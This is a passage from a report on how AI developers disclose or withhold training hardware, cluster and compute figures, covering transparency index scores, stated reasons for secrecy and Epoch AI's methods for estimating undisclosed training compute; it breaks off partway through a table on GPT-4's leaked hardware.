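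The uncertainty carries over to any estimate of training compute. Applying the usual MFU of 30 to 50 percent to 2.1 million H100 hours gives 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If OpenAI trained the larger model on 20 trillion tokens, an estimate from active parameters and tokens gives only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a quarter to a sixth as much. An exact token count would resolve much of this discrepancy. gpt-oss is a rare case in which the GPU-hours, chip type and active parameters are all public and the compute is still uncertain by a factor of several.

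### Anthropic: cloud providers, but no chips

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes the company's models, has an entry on the software and hardware used in development. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic lists cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud Platform, and the software tools PyTorch, JAX and Triton.

The entry doesn't identify the chip or give the split between the two clouds. Both companies rent out Nvidia GPUs as well as their own processors, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Anthropic could have trained Opus 4.7 on any one of these or on a mixture. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro does narrow the hardware to TPUs, but it doesn't specify the generation.

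The software Anthropic lists is consistent with using both GPUs and TPUs. Triton is a language for writing programs that run mainly on GPUs, and OpenAI used it to train gpt-oss on H100s. Developers often use Google's JAX with TPUs, though it also runs on GPUs. But "development" covers more than a final training run, and Anthropic may have used some of these tools only for experiments.

Anthropic's system cards are long and mostly cover capabilities and safety tests. The training sections of the Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 cards have headings for training data and process, thinking modes and crowd workers, and the Opus 4.6 card adds one for usage policy. Neither has a heading for hardware. The training section of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also opens with the sources of the data. These two products have the same weights but different safeguards, so one set of hardware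 figures would cover the pretraining of both.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has to publish a summary of its training content in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dates from July. The form covers a model's training data and isn't designed to show which chips Anthropic used or for how long.

### xAI: a famous cluster and little about the models

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has publicized its training site far more than Anthropic has. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had brought its Colossus cluster in Tennessee online with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Elon Musk, who founded the company, said that construction had taken 122 days and called Colossus the world's most powerful system for training AI.

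According to IT-Online, xAI's Colossus uses a three-tier Ethernet network, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI was then doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. TweakTown's *Elon Musk* reports that Musk later said more than 230,000 GPUs were training Grok at Colossus 1, and announced a first batch of 550,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs for a second site.

At Llama 3's average speed per GPU, 100,000 H100s could repeat the computation for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model in about 13 days. But the figures describe whole sites, which a company can divide among several jobs. Llama 3's training, for example, used only part of Meta's cluster. Musk's 230,000 GPUs could have been working on one Grok model, on several, or on one final run and many experiments.

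Announced capacity is even weaker evidence about any particular training run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, notes a delay between when a building is ready and when its GPUs are running. The planned 550,000 GPUs could not have trained anything until they were running.

In his best-known claim about a model's compute, Musk wrote that xAI had pretrained Grok 3 with ten times as much compute as Grok 2. His post didn't mention the cluster, but Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus and its 100,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware also reported that details of Grok 2's hardware were not widely available, so the ratio can't be used to calculate Grok 3's total compute. Meta's comparison of Muse Spark with Llama 4 Maverick is easier to use, because Meta had published GPU-hours for Maverick.

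*Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article on the release, likewise notes that xAI had not disclosed how much processing it used to train the model. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, a wiki page and so a weaker source than a document from xAI, the parameter counts and full architectures of Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 are also undisclosed. Epoch AI had to estimate the resources used to train Grok 4, which it put at 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and a cost of $490 million.

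## Has disclosure declined across the industry?

Meta, DeepSeek and Google have all published less about how they trained recent flagship models than they did about earlier ones, and OpenAI made the same change in 2023. But a few developers published detailed accounts in 2026, so disclosure has declined at particular companies, not across the whole industry.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the detailed accounts. It describes Evon v3.3, an open-weight model for English and eight Indian languages from the Indian company Gnani.AI. The table below compares Evon v3.3 with the main models covered so far. "Given" includes any figure that follows from others by a single multiplication or division. "Partial" means that a figure covers only some of the models or stages, or only narrows down the answer. For interconnect, "partial" means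 that the developer described how it grouped the chips but not how fast the links were.

| Model | Year | Weights | Chip type | Chip count | Interconnect | MFU | Duration | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | closed | given | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | closed | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | closed | given | partial | partial | absent | absent | absent |
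| Llama 3 | 2024 | open | given | given | given | given | partial | given |
| DeepSeek-V3 (with the 2025 hardware paper) | 2024 | open | given | given | given | given | given | given |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | open | given | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | closed | given | partial | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | open | given | absent | absent | absent | absent | given |
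| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | closed | partial | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | open | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | closed | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | closed | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | open | given | given | partial | absent | absent | absent |
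| Beam | 2026 | open | given | given | given | given | given | given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | closed | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Evon v3.3 | 2026 | open | given | given | partial | given | given | given |

The table covers release documents and technical papers, so it leaves out what OpenAI told journalists about GPT-6 Astra's cluster. xAI has no row because most of its published figures describe sites, not the training of a particular model.

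Four rows are complete or nearly so, two from 2024 and two from 2026. Five are empty, and four of those are from 2026. These are prominent models rather than a random sample, so the counts can't measure an industry trend. But the rows do show that OpenAI and Google began disclosing less in 2023, Meta in 2025 and DeepSeek in 2026.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known systematic evidence of a decline is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators range from training data to rules for users, and nine concern compute. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised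 the scores by 9.7 points on average.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

About half of the fall in the average comes from adding companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine returning companies averaged 49, which is 9 points below the 2024 average, while the average for all 13 companies was 17 points below it. The comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 average includes five companies that had dropped out by 2025.

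Six of the returning companies definitely lost points: Amazon (2), Anthropic (5), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google changed little.

The criteria also changed, for the first time since the index began. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with almost any description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. No one can tell how much of a company's loss comes from the new criteria without scoring the 2024 disclosures again under them.

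A change in participation may matter just as much. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports for the index, making new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed their training compute and hardware this way. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies contacted submitted a report. The index team scored six others, including Mistral and Anthropic, from public documents, so their scores include no new facts volunteered through a questionnaire. The 2023 edition also relied on public documents, and its average score was 37, close to the 2025 figure. Full participation may therefore have made the 2024 scores unusually high, which would explain part of the apparent decline.

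Missing reports can't explain Meta's fall, because Meta submitted one in 2025. Nor can they explain the reversal at AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that also submitted one. In 2024 AI21 disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Some companies also published late. British lawmakers scrutinized Google's delay in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI.

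### The nine compute indicators

The index's compute indicators are more relevant here than its total scores, and they are largely the same as in earlier editions. They cover compute for the final training run, compute including research and development, the run's duration and hardware, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divided its compute among teams.

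Wan and colleagues publish each company's compute score as a percentage, which the table below converts to points. Where the paper doesn't list every item a company earned, that company's items are inferred by elimination. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Company | Model | Weights | Total score | Compute points (of 9) | What earned the points |
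|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | open | 95 | 9 | Everything |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | closed | 72 | 9 | Everything |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | open | 66 | 2 | Provider, and one of duration, hardware or allocation |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | closed | 46 | 0 | Nothing |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | closed | 41 | 1 | Provider |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | closed | 39 | 1 | Provider |
| OpenAI | o3 | closed | 35 | 0 | Nothing |
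| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | open | 32 | 4 | Duration, hardware, provider and allocation |
| Meta | Llama 4 | open | 31 | 2 | Provider and carbon emissions |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | open | 26 | 1 | Provider |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | closed | 18 | 0 | Nothing |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | closed | 14 | 0 | Nothing |
| xAI | Grok 3 | closed | 14 | 1 | Provider |

Nine of the 13 companies earned the provider point, which only requires a company to say that it used its own cluster or to name the cloud it rented. The other eight indicators yielded 21 of a possible 104 points, and IBM and Writer together earned 16 of those 21. Only three or four companies disclosed both the type and the number of chips.

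Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google scored zero on the hardware point for Gemini 2.5, despite naming the chip, because it didn't give the number of TPUs. A count to one significant figure would have been enough. The duration point requires both the elapsed time and the hours of hardware used, which is probably why Meta earned nothing for the GPU-hours on Llama 4's model card.

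None of the nine indicators covers MFU or goodput, and a developer can earn the hardware point without disclosing how it connected its chips. Meta's long description of the Llama 3 network would therefore have added nothing to its score. A developer can also get a perfect compute score without giving a figure for every item, because a company that rents its machines can earn the energy, carbon or water point by explaining which information its provider hasn't supplied.

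The two companies with perfect scores also have comparatively cheap models. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer puts the cost of its model at about $7 million to $8 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 50 times IBM's total.

### How many open-weight models name a chip?

*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger group, about 4,000 of the most downloaded models as of early May 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. The researchers found no signs of the training hardware for more than 40 percent of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or about 41 percent.

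For each model, a program collected the model card, code repository and any linked paper, and searched them for terms associated with each chipmaker. Strong signals included "CUDA" for Nvidia, "libtpu" for Google and "Ascend" for Huawei. Product names such as A100 or H100 counted as medium evidence. A strong signal could be enough to identify the chipmaker. When the evidence was weaker, a language model made the final classification.

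This method probably overstates how many developers disclose their training hardware. People need CUDA to run a model on an Nvidia GPU as well as to train one, so ordinary installation instructions could produce a match. The strong signals also include OpenVINO, an Intel toolkit used mainly for running finished models. But the search can also miss hardware that a developer announced elsewhere. Ríos and colleagues note that some of the information exists only in Chinese-language announcements.

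Even a correct match gives very little information about a cluster. "Nvidia" covers both the V100s that trained GPT-3 and the GB300s that trained Beam, and it applies whether a developer used eight chips or 16,384. This method could also classify DeepSeek-V4 as trained on Nvidia chips because its report refers to CUDA, although DeepSeek didn't disclose which chips it used.

What the public knows about some developers' hardware comes from partners or the press. Mistral, for example, is linked to Nvidia GPUs through the cloud company CoreWeave. Z.ai was the only notable lab whose own documents showed that it had trained a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei announced its Ascend systems would support DeepSeek-V4 but didn't specify which stage of training had used them.

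Closed models seem to be worse documented. Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38 percent of closed models. They infer that the share of developers who disclosed it themselves is lower still. The 38 percent isn't directly comparable with the results for open models because the samples and methods differ. Both figures show that hardware information is scarce now, but not whether it was more common before.

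### A GPU-hour ledger from India

A small developer can disclose a lot in a few tables, as Gnani.AI did for Evon v3.3, a mixture-of-experts model with 31.75 billion parameters, 3.31 billion of them active. Gnani.AI started from a pretrained Nvidia model, expanded its vocabulary for Indian scripts, and continued pretraining on 1.27 trillion tokens using 256 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

Raj and colleagues give the number of tokens, the speed per GPU and the GPU-hours for each stage of this continued pretraining. The speed and the GPU-hours can therefore be checked against each other:

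| Stage | Tokens | Tokens per second per GPU | MFU | GPU-hours implied by the speed (calculated) | GPU-hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training | 974 billion | 10,826 | 25% | 25,000 | 25,147 |
| Higher-quality data | 195 billion | 11,226 | 26% | 4,820 | 4,988 |
| Long passages | 99.9 billion | 6,563 | 27% | 4,230 | 4,977 |

The first two stages match to within 4 percent. For the third, the reported figure is 18 percent higher because, according to the report, Gnani counted all the time it had the cluster reserved, including startup and recovery. The first two figures are so close to what the steady speed implies that they may leave out most of the downtime. Even careful accounting can therefore mix GPU-hours that include downtime with GPU-hours that mostly exclude it.

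Fine-tuning took another 17,205 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 763. Two small additional items bring the total to about 53,200 GPU-hours, less than 2 percent of what DeepSeek reported for V3. That is equivalent to about nine days on the 256 GPUs.

The ledger excludes failed runs, retries and experiments. One excluded experiment used 120 billion tokens, which would take about 3,100 GPU-hours at the speed of the broad stage. The ledger also omits Nvidia's pretraining of the original model, which probably took far more compute than anything Gnani did. Evon is a good example of clear accounting, but its ledger doesn't cover a whole model's training from scratch.

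Beam and Gemma 4 are counter-examples to a general decline in disclosure. Beam is the stronger one because Reflection did all of the pretraining itself and used as much compute as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. For Gemma 4, Google disclosed little beyond the chip types and counts.

### Do closed weights, size or date predict silence?

Of these three, closed weights are the most clearly linked to nondisclosure. No closed model in the first table has a full figure for chip count, MFU, duration or GPU-hours, while every open-weight model except DeepSeek-V4 has at least a partial figure for one of them. Similarly, in the index, Writer was the only company with a closed flagship to earn a compute point for anything except naming its provider. Closed weights don't rule out disclosure, though, since Google published both a chip count and an MFU for PaLM, a closed model.

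Comparisons within a company are more convincing, because they rule out differences in corporate culture. Google publishes chip counts for Gemma but not for Gemini. OpenAI gave GPU-hours for gpt-oss but not for GPT-6 Astra, and Meta disclosed the least about its first closed frontier model. But Google's and OpenAI's open models are also much smaller than their flagships, so these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of openness from that of size.

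The effect of model size on disclosure is harder to test, because developers that withhold hardware details usually also withhold the figures needed to calculate compute. Using Epoch AI's estimates, Wan and colleagues find that the developers of the models thought to need the most compute disclose the least. Llama 3 is the largest model with a nearly complete row in the first table. V4-Pro's row is empty, even though its weights are open and, by the standard estimate, its pretraining used only about a quarter as much compute as Llama 3's.

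A report's date alone predicts little about how much it discloses, since the emptiest rows in the table and two of the fullest are from 2026. Disclosure may also depend on whom a company sells to. IBM, Writer and AI21, the three highest scorers in the index, sell mainly to other businesses. But the index puts Amazon in the same category, and Amazon earned only the provider point for compute.

### Detail without a model's name

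Some of the missing detail has appeared in papers about hardware and software, such as Meta's paper on its 98,304-GPU test and Google's paper on the Ironwood TPU. Neither paper names a model the company trained on the machines it describes. An engineer can learn more about large clusters from these papers than from most model reports of any year.

Companies have long published systems papers, including Nvidia's 2021 paper on its training software, so the information has not simply moved there from model reports. DeepSeek's 2025 hardware paper also linked a cluster to a released model, naming V3 and giving its MFU. Meta and Google now make that link less often. Without it, readers can learn how fast a cluster runs and how often it fails, but not how long it spent training the model they are using.

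## Why do developers withhold cluster details?

Developers that withhold hardware figures rarely explain why. When they do, they mostly cite competition, and sometimes security. Outsiders infer other possible motives, such as export controls and supply contracts, from how companies behave, but can confirm few of them.

### Reasons developers have stated

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known explanation when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He told Fortune that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI didn't want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when more capable models could easily do harm. The resulting article, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), lists the number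 of GPUs and the carbon footprint among the details OpenAI withheld. But Sutskever was defending the secrecy as a whole, so his answer doesn't show whether OpenAI thought a GPU count would help a rival or had decided to withhold everything.

Google has given the most specific reasons, in its answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford CRFM published them item by item:

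| Figure requested | Google's stated reason for withholding it |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | Combined with other details, it could expose trade secrets and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer the model |
| Compute including research | The same, and FLOP may be an increasingly flawed proxy for capability or risk |
| Duration | None |
| Number of chips | None (Google named the chip) |
| Energy and carbon emissions | Precise, consistent measurement isn't yet feasible, and there is no standard method |
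| Water | No standard method for a single model (Google gave a company-wide total) |
| Division of compute among teams | None |
| Total cost | It could show competitors Google's research investments and product plans |

Google's main argument concerns what competitors could learn by combining the compute, the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data. However, Google also withheld the number of parameters and the size of the training data, so publishing the compute would not have given competitors all of this information. Google's point that FLOP is a flawed proxy is a warning against misreading the compute figure, and Google could have published that warning alongside the figure.

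The explanation for withholding the energy figure is weaker. The index accepted an estimate to one significant figure, and its sample answer multiplied training FLOP by a conversion factor. Google could have done the same, but outsiders could then have reversed the calculation to recover the FLOP. The real reason may therefore be to protect the compute figure, although Google doesn't say so.

Anthropic's reasons are much less specific. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the same reply for eight of the nine compute items, including water use. It says that the information is proprietary and that Anthropic withholds it to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. For the ninth item, the compute provider, the report cites partnerships with Google and Amazon but calls the split between hardware owners confidential. The index team drafted this document, but Wan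 and colleagues attribute the standard reply to Anthropic, which used it for 27 of the 100 indicators. Since the same reply covers both water use and FLOP, it looks more like a general policy than a judgment about each figure.

Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33 indicators, but Wan and colleagues report no reasons from it. They also quote no explanation from Meta or xAI for their missing compute figures. Seven other companies declined to take part in the index. One argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, but the index's three highest scorers all sell to other businesses. Another said its team was too busy. That is a fair objection to a 100-item questionnaire, but it doesn't explain leaving a chip count out of a release document.

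### How much would each figure help a rival?

Total training compute would probably help a competitor more than any other basic hardware figure. If a rival learns that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and calculates that its own methods would need 2 × 10^26 for the same test results, it knows that methods four times as efficient exist, though not what they are. It could also guess from the model's price and speed that the model has 100 billion to 200 billion active parameters. Dividing the compute by six times the parameter count then gives an estimate of 42 trillion to 83 trillion training tokens.

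Rounding a training compute total wouldn't hide much. If a developer reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP, rounded to one significant figure, the true total would be between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10^25, within 10 percent of the reported number. Outsiders who have to assume a typical model FLOP utilization (MFU) can't expect to estimate the total to better than a factor of three. Google's fear that rivals would learn something from a rounded total is therefore reasonable, even if they would learn little about how to reproduce the model.

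A chip count is less useful to a rival who doesn't know how long the training run lasted. OpenAI also doesn't always treat the count as sensitive. It withheld GPT-4's GPU count but told journalists the approximate count for GPT-6 Astra, which was a company record and good publicity.

A parallelism layout can reveal details of the model's architecture. If a developer reported that it had spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs, with four on each GPU, readers would know that every layer had 256 experts, as in DeepSeek-V3. This is a good reason to withhold the layout of a closed model, but not of an open-weight model, because anyone can find the number of experts in the downloaded files.

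Companies advertise their total computing capacity, so it is hardly secret. According to Briefly's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money*, OpenAI reported that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue rose from $2 billion to over $20 billion. But companies don't disclose how they divide this capacity among training runs, experiments and customers. If rivals saw a large shift toward reinforcement learning, for example, they would know where the company expected to make progress. Google's worry about exposing its research investments is therefore a more convincing reason to withhold this breakdown than to withhold the size of a data center.

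### Motives that observers infer

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their large investments in compute as a "core competitive differentiator" and deliberately withhold details about them. This fits what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have said, but it doesn't explain why IBM and Writer earned every compute point. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter a great deal, since the market neither forces companies to disclose nor prevents them from doing so. IBM and Writer may also lose less by disclosing, because their models are cheaper and they aren't competing to build the most capable ones.

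Export controls are the most plausible motive specific to Chinese developers. Ríos and colleagues note that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and that Chinese companies are reportedly acquiring some of them illicitly. A developer that had trained on restricted chips would have a reason not to name them. Chinese developers may also face pressure from their own government. Ríos and colleagues cite a Tom's Hardware report that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei hardware. If so, disclosing the use of Nvidia chips could embarrass the company in China.

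This would explain why DeepSeek named the export-compliant chip it used for V3 but not the chip it used for V4. It might also explain why it didn't report V4's GPU-hours. V4-Pro's size and training data imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so if DeepSeek reported, say, 3 million GPU-hours, readers could calculate an average of about 900 TFLOP/s per GPU. V3 averaged 343, so an increase that large would suggest a newer chip. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any of this, and its silence isn't evidence that it broke export rules.

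There is little evidence that supply contracts require secrecy. The index generally awarded a point when a company explained clearly that a contract prevented it from answering. In its reply, Anthropic calls the split between hardware owners confidential but doesn't cite a contract, so the secrecy may be its own choice. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in the 2024 index but named none in 2025. A new agreement could have caused that change, but so could a stricter disclosure policy or a more complicated mix of suppliers.

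Developers might withhold details about individual models because a very expensive training run that produced a mediocre model would look bad to investors. But they seem to have an incentive to disclose their total capacity, as OpenAI's comparison of computing power and revenue suggests. Developers don't mention investors in any of the stated reasons above.

Google cites security as a reason for withholding FLOP figures, but it is hard to see how those would help an attacker. Security is a better reason to withhold a cluster's location and network details, which could help someone plan sabotage or steal a model's parameters. Companies don't consistently withhold these, though. OpenAI named Abilene as GPT-5.5's training site, xAI publicizes Colossus, and Meta described the network behind Llama 3 in detail. The best defense of the security rationale is that a general address is less sensitive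 than a current network plan or the knowledge of which building holds an unreleased model.

Developers may also have a legal motive. Some laws impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so a developer close to the threshold might prefer not to publish a total. This would be a reason to withhold FLOP and any set of figures from which it can be calculated, but not the chip type alone. It would also matter less for a model whose compute was clearly above the threshold by anyone's estimate. No developer quoted here gives this reason, although Google's complaint that FLOP is a flawed proxy for risk would also be an argument against such thresholds.

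The other legal motive is copyright. Wan and colleagues infer that lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. A developer worried about lawsuits might also withhold the number of tokens, which would prevent outsiders from estimating compute from the model. But a token count doesn't identify any book or website, so copyright is a much better reason to withhold a list of sources than to withhold the total.

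Release documents have also shifted their focus from engineering to safety testing. Anthropic published a 120-page safety report with Claude Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). Fortune argued for more openness of this kind and asked whether a backlash against alarming test results would discourage other companies. The shift may explain why hardware isn't the main subject of these documents, but it doesn't explain why developers omit even a paragraph on it or don't publish a separate engineering report. Reflection covered both engineering and safety testing in its report on Beam.

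### Which figures would cost little to publish?

Chip type is the easiest detail for most American developers to disclose, because suppliers often announce it anyway and many rivals buy the same chips. Goodput and failure rates also reveal little about a model. Google published both for Gemini 2.5, and other engineers could learn from its account of how it handled failures.

A developer could also give a rounded chip count and leave out the duration. AI21 Labs similarly became less precise about its hardware. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 TPU v4s for its Jurassic-2 model. In 2025, it gave only a total of about 1,500 processors for Jamba, roughly 60 percent from Nvidia and 40 percent from Google.

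Reporting total compute as a broad range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would reveal less to competitors than a rounded figure. Developers could also delay disclosure. Competitors could have used GPT-4's compute to judge OpenAI's efficiency in 2023, but the same number would be of little commercial use in late 2026. Competition is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold details at launch than to withhold them indefinitely.

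The strongest argument for secrecy is that rivals can combine figures that are harmless on their own. Once they know the chip type, chip count and MFU, they need only the run's duration to calculate its training compute, and release dates limit how long it could have lasted. If a run on 100,000 GPUs could have taken anywhere from one to four months, its compute is known to within a factor of four. Regular disclosure could also make omissions revealing. If a company published its chip count for every model except the latest, rivals would look for a smaller run, a new supplier or a setback. A company can avoid both problems by withholding everything, but the public then loses even the figures that would have done the company no harm.

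### Why some developers publish anyway

Developers who release a model's weights lose part of the reason for secrecy, since anyone who downloads the weights can see the model's size and structure. Users of these models can also benefit from knowing the training hardware, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. The differences arise because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total then rounds to 1,010.

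Such differences can accumulate through a model's layers. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of the hardware running the model. They also cite tests in which GLM-4.6, a Z.ai model, scored from about 0 to 85 percent on the same science questions depending on which company hosted it. A score near zero more likely reflects a faulty setup than a difference between chips. Users looking for the cause need to know the chip type, the number format and the software. They don't need the number of GPUs or the length of the training run, so this incentive can't explain everything Meta published about Llama 3.

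Meta no longer has this incentive for Muse Spark, whose weights are closed. But *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also reorganized its AI laboratories after critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data. New managers or greater caution could therefore explain some of the change in disclosure, and Meta hasn't given a reason that would distinguish their effects from the effect of closing the weights.

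Publishing can also earn a developer a reputation for efficiency. DeepSeek became famous partly for V3's small number of GPU-hours and low rental cost, though it may not have expected so much attention. This gives developers more reason to publish flattering figures than unflattering ones. Meta, for example, advertised the efficiency of its new methods without disclosing Muse Spark's total compute.

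Companies also use computing power to attract researchers. SemiAnalysis describes Meta's unusually high pay offers in 2025 alongside its effort to give each researcher far more computing capacity. A candidate choosing between laboratories would care about that capacity, but not about the MFU of an old training run. Recruitment therefore gives a company a reason to announce its clusters, and perhaps to let its engineers publish papers about them, but no reason to say which models it trained on them.

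Business customers may want more documentation because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Wan and colleagues suggest this may be why companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the others for disclosing data, compute and other development resources. But the IBM advertising they quote emphasizes pirated data, bias and security. These concerns explain disclosure about training data better than disclosure about GPUs, so IBM's perfect compute score may come more from a general policy of openness.

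Chip suppliers have the clearest commercial reason to name the hardware behind a famous model. Nvidia's chief executive publicized the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would use its Trainium chips to train its largest models. Both statements described the hardware in more detail than the developers' system cards did. Google has the same incentive to promote its TPUs, yet it didn't name the TPU generation that trained Gemini 3 Pro.

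## How do outsiders estimate training compute when the figures are missing?

Outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute by combining whatever developers, suppliers and journalists have made public. Many published estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling* page. Epoch AI calculates some estimates by multiplying published figures and makes rough guesses at others from test scores.

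### Four methods, from most to least reliable

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own total | A published FLOP figure | The developer may not say which stages it counted |
| Model and data | Active parameters and training tokens | Leaves out attention and reinforcement learning |
| Hardware and time | Chip type, chip count, duration, number format and MFU | Someone usually has to assume the MFU |
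| Test scores | Results on tests that models of known compute have also taken | Newer models get better scores from the same compute |

The first method is rarely available. In a mid-2025 list of 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, Epoch AI attributes only one figure, Inflection-2's, directly to a developer's announcement. Eight of the models have no figure, only a judgment that they were above that threshold.

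The hardware method usually combines disclosed figures with assumptions. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of V100 time, but it didn't disclose the number format or utilization. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization. It also assumed a 16-bit format because a large company was training the model in 2020. Multiplying the V100 time by the chip's peak 16-bit speed and the assumed utilization gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

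When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's scores on benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare models. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across all the benchmarks.

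To test this method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated them from the rest:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

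Over the whole test, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses only test scores. The largest error in the table was for DeepSeek-V2, which was unusually efficient and so scored like a model with several times its compute. The method could overestimate the compute of a closed model with efficient training methods for the same reason.

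Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which include many of the leading models released since late 2024. These models also use a lot of compute while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Each entry in the database also has a confidence label, which stands for a 90 percent confidence interval:

| Label | Stated error | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
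| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | Only the utilization is assumed |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | The number format is also unknown |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 either way | Hardware and duration are plausible ranges |

A factor of 31 either way means the highest value in the interval is almost a thousand times the lowest. The label applies to the least certain of three figures, which are compute, parameter count and training data size, so it can make a good compute figure look less certain than it is.

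### GPT-4: an estimate that depends on a leak

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On its methods page, it says that the estimate relies on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the duration. The figure closely matches a leak that SemiAnalysis published in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released the model. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources", but they didn't name them. The details were for paying subscribers, but *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost, and Longport (2023), a financial site, repeated them:

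| Input | Value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 25,000 Nvidia A100s | Leak |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days | Leak |
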